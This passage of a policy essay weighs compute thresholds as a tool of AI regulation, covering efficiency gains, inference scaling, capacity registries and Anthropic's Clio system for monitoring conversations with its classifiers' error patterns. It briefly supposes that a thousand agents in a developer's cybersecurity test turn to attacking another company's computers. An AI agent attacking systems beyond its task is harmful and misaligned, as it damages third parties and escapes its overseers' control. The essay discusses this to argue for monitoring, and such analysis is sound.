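The right value of g is very uncertain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites two studies of image recognition. In one, the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell by 97.7 per cent in seven years, a gain of 1.7 times a year. The other found that compute requirements halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. For language models, the paper cites a company's claim to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of its price two years later. That is a gain of about 3.2 times a year, but part of the saving came from cheaper chips.

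More recent figures are higher and harder to interpret. Hall reports that Marin's newer training recipe should be 6.7 times as efficient as its previous one, but was 3.6 times as fast on the chips Marin used. Both figures compare Marin with itself, so some of the gain may come from adopting methods that other developers already had. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay from 2024, notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. If such a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with roughly 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which implies that training efficiency improved about ninefold a year. This probably exaggerates progress, because a small model can match a large one on a few popular tests and still be worse at most other things.

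All of these figures are below 16 times a year, but even at the rate in the slow row of the table, a law that took two years to pass would start with a threshold about nine times too high for the ability that prompted it.

### Hooker's criticism of thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, is probably the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In July 2024, she asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) whether a model's risks change at some particular amount of compute. She argued that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that thresholds written into law are therefore likely to fail. Small models keep improving, and a count of training compute leaves out what a model gains from inference.

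Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a summary of her essay for policymakers, recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and other tests alongside or instead of compute. It also warns that fixed thresholds could draw AI safety staff away from near-term harms. Cohere sells language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but its recommendations are fairly modest.

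Pilz, Heim and Brown had published a different view of falling requirements eight months earlier. They accept that greater efficiency lets more people train a model of a given ability, which they call the access effect. But it also lets anyone with a fixed budget train a better model, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a university can afford 10^23 FLOP and a large company 10^26, and both become ten times as efficient. The university can now train a model that used to take 10^24 FLOP, and the company one that used to take 10^27. Others reached the university's new level some time ago, but nobody has reached the company's before. New and dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in models from the biggest spenders, and governments that watch those companies should get some warning.

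Pilz and colleagues list several exceptions. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing power gives the leader almost no advantage. A leader can also give away its advantage by publishing a model's weights. And a warning helps only if there is a defence to prepare, and there may be none against biological weapons.

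Covenant-72B provides some evidence on both sides. Lidin and colleagues compared it with five other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which random guessing scores about 25 per cent. The compute totals below come from the usual sum of 6 × parameters × tokens:

| Model | Where it was trained | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centralised cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |
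| LLM360 K2 | Centralised cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Centralised cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% |

When the training compute of two models differs by no more than a factor of about five, the difference is a poor guide to what they can do. Hooker could cite Consilience, which used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and did no better than guessing, though the comparison is a little unfair because Consilience's developers were still training it. Covenant-72B also slightly outscored LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the compute.

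Pilz and colleagues could point out that the best open internet run of early 2026 roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released nearly three years earlier, in July 2023. That lag would probably be shorter for a conventional run of the same size, and much shorter for a fine-tuned or distilled model. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that makes internet training better, as Google has done with DiLoCo. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the related point that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

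OpenAI's o1 doesn't fit either view neatly. A very large spender was first with reasoning models, as Pilz and colleagues would predict, but the smaller o1-mini probably fell below 10^26 FLOP. A rule applied to each model separately would therefore probably have missed o1-mini, unlike a rule that covers a company because of its largest model.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Hooker is right that no particular number of FLOP marks the point where models become dangerous, and Pilz and colleagues are probably right about who will reach dangerous capabilities first. A government can therefore use a threshold to identify which companies to watch, but a threshold can't delay other people's access to a capability by more than a few years.

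### What a lower threshold would cost in privacy

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, and Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above it to grow by more each year. Hyperdimensional points out that a regulator that raises the threshold to spare small developers will miss small models that can do what only large ones could do a few years earlier.

A regulator more worried about what it misses could lower the threshold. The table shows what each step down would newly cover, with H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak:

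| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost at $5.60 an hour | Time on eight H100s | Work it would newly cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $5.2 million | 13 years | Marin's 2026 model |
| 10^23 | $520,000 | 16 months | Covenant-72B |
| 10^22 | $52,000 | 7 weeks | INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B |
| 10^21 | $5,200 | 5 days | Fine-tuning Covenant-72B into a chatbot |

Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would mostly add companies and well-funded research groups, whose training totals aren't personal data. At 10^22, the rule would also cover university laboratories and a few determined individuals. At 10^21, it would cover the doctoral student if she ran her eight rented chips for a working week, and her training record would be information about her. AlphaFold 2 used less than 10^23, so a general rule meant to catch specialised models of that size would need a threshold below 10^23, closer to the levels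 that cover university laboratories and individuals.

Training over the internet makes it harder to predict how a compute threshold would affect privacy, because the number of people involved depends on their hardware as well as the threshold. Covenant-72B used 18 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B but probably involved far fewer people. With a threshold of 10^22, a law that required only the organiser to report a run would record one company for Pluralis-8B. If the organiser also had to identify every contributor, the law could collect the names and home internet addresses of hundreds of private graphics card owners. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Requiring a register of everyone in a network that size would be one of the broadest compute rules anyone has considered, and most of the people registered would only have lent a computer.

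Those names would also be of little use. In Pluralis-8B, no participant had the whole model, and a person who lends a graphics card doesn't decide what the model learns. The organiser usually chooses the data and design, so requiring the organiser to report would collect the useful information without involving contributors. Some developers hope to do without an organiser, although Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training system in 2025. If one appeared, it would be unclear who should report, and a government would have to choose between approaching contributors and leaving the run unregulated.

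Strict rules on small distributed runs might harm privacy in another way. Kryś and colleagues point out that the same methods can train a model on private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, without moving the data to a central company. Several hospitals could each train on their own patients' notes and share only the changes to the model. Those changes still come from the notes, so they would need protection too, but sharing them is better than sending every record to one developer.

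A regulator could avoid most of this by adding other triggers instead of lowering the compute threshold. California's SB 1047, before the governor vetoed it, combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of $100 million, so the compute needed to trigger it would have risen as computing became cheaper. Adding a cost trigger spares small developers but does nothing about small, capable models. The EU's AI Act lets regulators judge a model by its abilities, which suits those models better. Officials can test a published model without learning anything about the people whose machines trained it. But they can test it only after it exists, when anyone may already have a copy if its weights are public.

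## Measurements of inference: what governing the running of models would involve

A rule that counts training compute has nothing more to measure once a training run ends. Most of a model's effects, good or bad, come afterwards, when people run it. Inference challenges the case for compute governance more than small training runs do, because it takes place on far more machines, some in people's homes, and its input is whatever people type, including their symptoms, debts and complaints about their boss. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of possible controls on inference, describes compute governance as currently practised as "a governance of training".

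### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion, or 26 per cent of the total, on inference. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the figures for the last few months of the year were projections. It also leaves out whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and training.

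Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and an implied $2.7 billion for inference, which is 40 per cent of the combined total. The inference figure is calculated from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent, assuming that compute was the only cost of serving customers.

Even within research and training, the runs that produce finished models account for a minority of compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. On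 this estimate, final runs took only about 7 per cent of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, including inference.

A training threshold counts roughly that 7 per cent, though the European Commission's method also includes some of the computing used to make training data. The percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

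The part outside the thresholds seems to be growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running models as agents, which carry out long tasks by taking one action after another. Demand for tokens appears to be growing faster still, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

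### How much extra inference improves a model

A user can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for how much this helps. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

log₁₀(effective training compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(increase in inference)

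Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and a user runs it with 10,000 times the normal inference compute. Adding the exponents gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU's and California's thresholds.

OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, so multiples of that size are realistic. But Ord accepts that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference adds nothing. He also expects the gains to be largest on problems whose answers someone can check, such as mathematics and programming.

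Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared Ord's argument with benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent. Models trained with a tenth as much compute used 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. He concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). Ord's rule implies about 27 times. The two token counts in the GPQA Diamond example differ by a factor of only 14, so the increase there was smaller than he concludes.

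The two therefore roughly agree on the exchange rate but disagree about how far the exchange can go. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. The gap could also widen on hard problems. When he compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, the larger one gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming.

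These observations cover models that developers chose to release, so they mix the effects of more training compute with those of newer methods. Ruiloba Portilla also did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt to superintelligence based on training thresholds, although he writes that the conclusions are not necessarily the institute's. His evidence makes Ord's 10^24 example look unlikely for most tasks, but doesn't show that it will stay unlikely, because on several benchmarks newer models can make good use of more tokens than older ones could.

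The exchange rate also helps explain why training and inference budgets are similar in size. A developer can improve performance by spending more on either, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* points out, so it makes sense to spend comparable amounts on both. Under Ord's rule, the cheapest way to reach a given performance is to spend 70 cents on inference for each dollar of training, so inference would take 41 per cent of the total. The actual shares above range from 26 to about 50 per cent. The match is partly coincidence, since real research budgets include so many experiments, but it suggests that inference won't shrink back to a minor expense.

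### What this does to training thresholds

Ord thinks rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance based on training thresholds. Another version of the argument, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses the softer phrase "potentially undermine", which fits the later evidence better.

A regulator could try to fix a threshold by adding inference compute to the total, but Ord objects that the rule would then apply to a use of a model instead of the model itself. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. The rule would also reduce privacy, because somebody would have to record how much compute each customer used on each task. When the customer is a private individual, that record is personal data.

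Ord's own tentative fix avoids this. It would keep the 10^26 FLOP threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from a lot of inference. The rule would be more complicated, as he admits, but only developers would have to report anything.

Training models to reason already distorts the compute totals. Epoch AI estimates that spending about $2 million on this training let $20 million of initial training achieve what had previously taken $200 million. It thinks this is why OpenAI could train GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5.

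Writing four months before OpenAI released o1, Heim and Koessler (2024) made a fairly modest case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argued that training compute was then the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. A training compute threshold becomes less accurate when inference adds to a model's abilities, but officials can still use it to pick out models to examine. *Beyond Training* reports that later writers are converging on much the same view, that thresholds are useful for screening but can't be the whole regime.

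Heim and Pilz's earlier argument that the biggest spenders reach new abilities first also holds up fairly well, because a company that can afford the largest training run can usually afford the most inference.

### One copy at home and a service for a billion people

How much of this a compute rule can reach depends on scale. Take a model with 70 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, it fills about 35 gigabytes. A workstation with two 24-gigabyte graphics cards can hold it, and so can a desktop computer with enough shared memory. Each token takes 2 × 70 billion FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP would produce:

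10^26 ÷ (2 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^14 tokens

At an assumed 20 tokens a second, the workstation would need more than a million years to produce that many tokens. Running continuously for a year, it would do about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half of what the doctoral student in Kuala Lumpur used in one day of fine-tuning. A compute rule strict enough to cover this workstation would also cover an enormous number of ordinary computers.

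Suppose a company offers the same model to a billion people, who each use 10,000 tokens a day. Together they would pass 10^26 FLOP in 71 days. The company would need about 55,000 H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak, and probably more, because inference tends to use chips less fully than training does. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, these chips would draw about 60 megawatts, far more than a home could supply.

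Single copies would matter less if the models people can download were far behind the best ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap on that index was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months.

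The best open-weight models are often too big for a workstation. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 336 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. But a rented server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes and costs about $1,075 a day at the price used earlier. In 2025, the best models that fit on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Ord suggests these copies are less worrying if a model is impressive only when it reasons at great length, because whoever downloads or steals it still has to pay for the reasoning. That protection may not last. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of AI tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost about $137 in a year and less than $2 the year after.

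### Counting capacity without reading prompts

Advocates of compute governance reasonably reply that large-scale inference still needs data centres. If a government knows who has the chips, it can estimate the most inference anyone could run, without having to read any prompts.

Epoch AI has shown that even outsiders can do a rough version of this count. It estimated the computing capacity of five leading developers from their statements about electrical power, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. For OpenAI, the 90 per cent range runs from about 1.25 million to 2.2 million H100 equivalents. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses.

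The method can't separate inference from training either. A regulator would need the company's own figures to do that, which are commercial secrets but contain almost no personal data. Alternatively, a cloud provider could classify the work from the workload's power use and network traffic.

The growth of inference weakens training thresholds but makes this kind of rule more useful. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Access to chips then limits what people can do with a finished model as well as who can train one. He also warns that companies can spread inference across many sites more easily than training, so looking for the largest buildings will reveal less. A registry that adds up each owner's chips would be less affected.

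However, an upper limit on capacity is a loose constraint. A thousand agents running the 70-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens a second each would need only ten to thirty H100s for the calculations, and perhaps a hundred or more if every agent kept a long history in memory. That is still far below the limit of about 758 H100s in the November rule on remote access.

Even so few chips could be enough to do harm. Suppose a developer runs a thousand agents in a cybersecurity test, and several hundred of them then attack another company's computers. The harm would come from many agents running at once. A training threshold might identify the underlying model as one to watch, but it would not reveal the attack on its own, because the amount of compute used in training is the same whether a company runs one copy or a thousand.

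Measuring capacity would not reveal the attack either. Even if each agent used a whole H100, the thousand agents would use less than 0.1 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. To notice such an attack, somebody would have to watch what the agents were doing. This need not reduce the public's privacy, because the agents would belong to the developer and would be working on a test instead of a customer's request. A rule requiring developers to monitor their own agents during evaluations would be narrow and fairly protective of privacy.

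### What developers already read

Monitoring customers is harder to justify, although developers already do it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Automatic classifiers look for harmful conversations and can block them, and a few authorised staff may read flagged conversations. The analysis excludes business customers who have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no data.

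The classifiers make mistakes in both directions. They often flagged requests for help with a CV, possibly because CVs contain a lot of personal information, and they flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as dangerous. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31 per cent of one group of conversations involving role-play on sensitive themes. A false alarm about a CV is itself a privacy problem, because a stranger may read someone's address and employment history.

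Clio is Anthropic's attempt to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a large sample and summarises it, leaving out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
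5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see only the groups, which have titles such as "Explain scientific concepts and conduct academic research". Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which is cheap enough to do routinely.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 per cent in the right category. On a similar set about harmful topics, which would interest a regulator more, its accuracy was 84 per cent, though they attribute part of the drop to poor test data.

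The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. An automatic auditor found information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation in about 10 per cent of the conversations, 1.5 per cent of their summaries and none of the final descriptions of groups of conversations. The auditor was wrong on 2 per cent of a deliberately hard test set, so the 1.5 per cent figure is approximate.

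Outside tests of the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, have had mixed results. In 2026 Anthropic used it to let three research groups study about 250,000 conversations each, and says the researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

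In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system and recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of invented medical chats. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort against the real service. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial College audit did not adequately rule out their attack, and they want formal guarantees that mathematically limit what the results can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. If a law required companies to publish such results, a regulator could ask for simple counts instead, which are easier to protect.

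A regulator would also have to read the results carefully, because Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes give the worst interpretation of a conversation. If a researcher asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial, making harm look far more common than it is.

### What aggregates leave out

Reports about groups can show how many people ask a chatbot for legal advice, but they are much less useful for stopping a particular person. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. This helped it find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines. No conversation broke the rules on its own, so reading them one at a time would probably not have exposed the network.

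Even in this form, Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. The case for compute governance began with such an example, a user who gets the design of a pathogen from a model. Catching that user requires running a classifier on every conversation, and someone may then have to read the ones it flags.

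| Kind of oversight | What someone or something reads | Personal data involved | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating capacity from outside | Power figures, company accounts, studies of data centres | Almost none | How a company divides its chips, and what they do |
| Capacity reports from operators | Numbers of chips and hours of use | Almost none if the customers are companies | Small deployments and all misuse |
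| Group-level analysis, such as Clio | A program reads sampled conversations, and analysts read descriptions of groups | A great deal goes in, and very little should come out | Rare misuse, and who was responsible |
| Classifiers with human review | A program reads the conversations, and staff may read flagged ones | Full text, linked to an account | Misuse that the classifier doesn't recognise |

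The first two kinds of oversight fit the claim that compute rules can be narrow and protect privacy, but the last two have little to do with compute, since a developer can read conversations whether or not anyone measures its compute. A law could still limit the harm to privacy by keeping the text with the developer, sending the regulator only group-level figures, and requiring a court order before anyone links a result to an account.

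The workstation with the 70-billion-parameter model has no such monitoring. Its owner can ask about an illness without any company keeping a record, but a criminal can use the same privacy to avoid a classifier.
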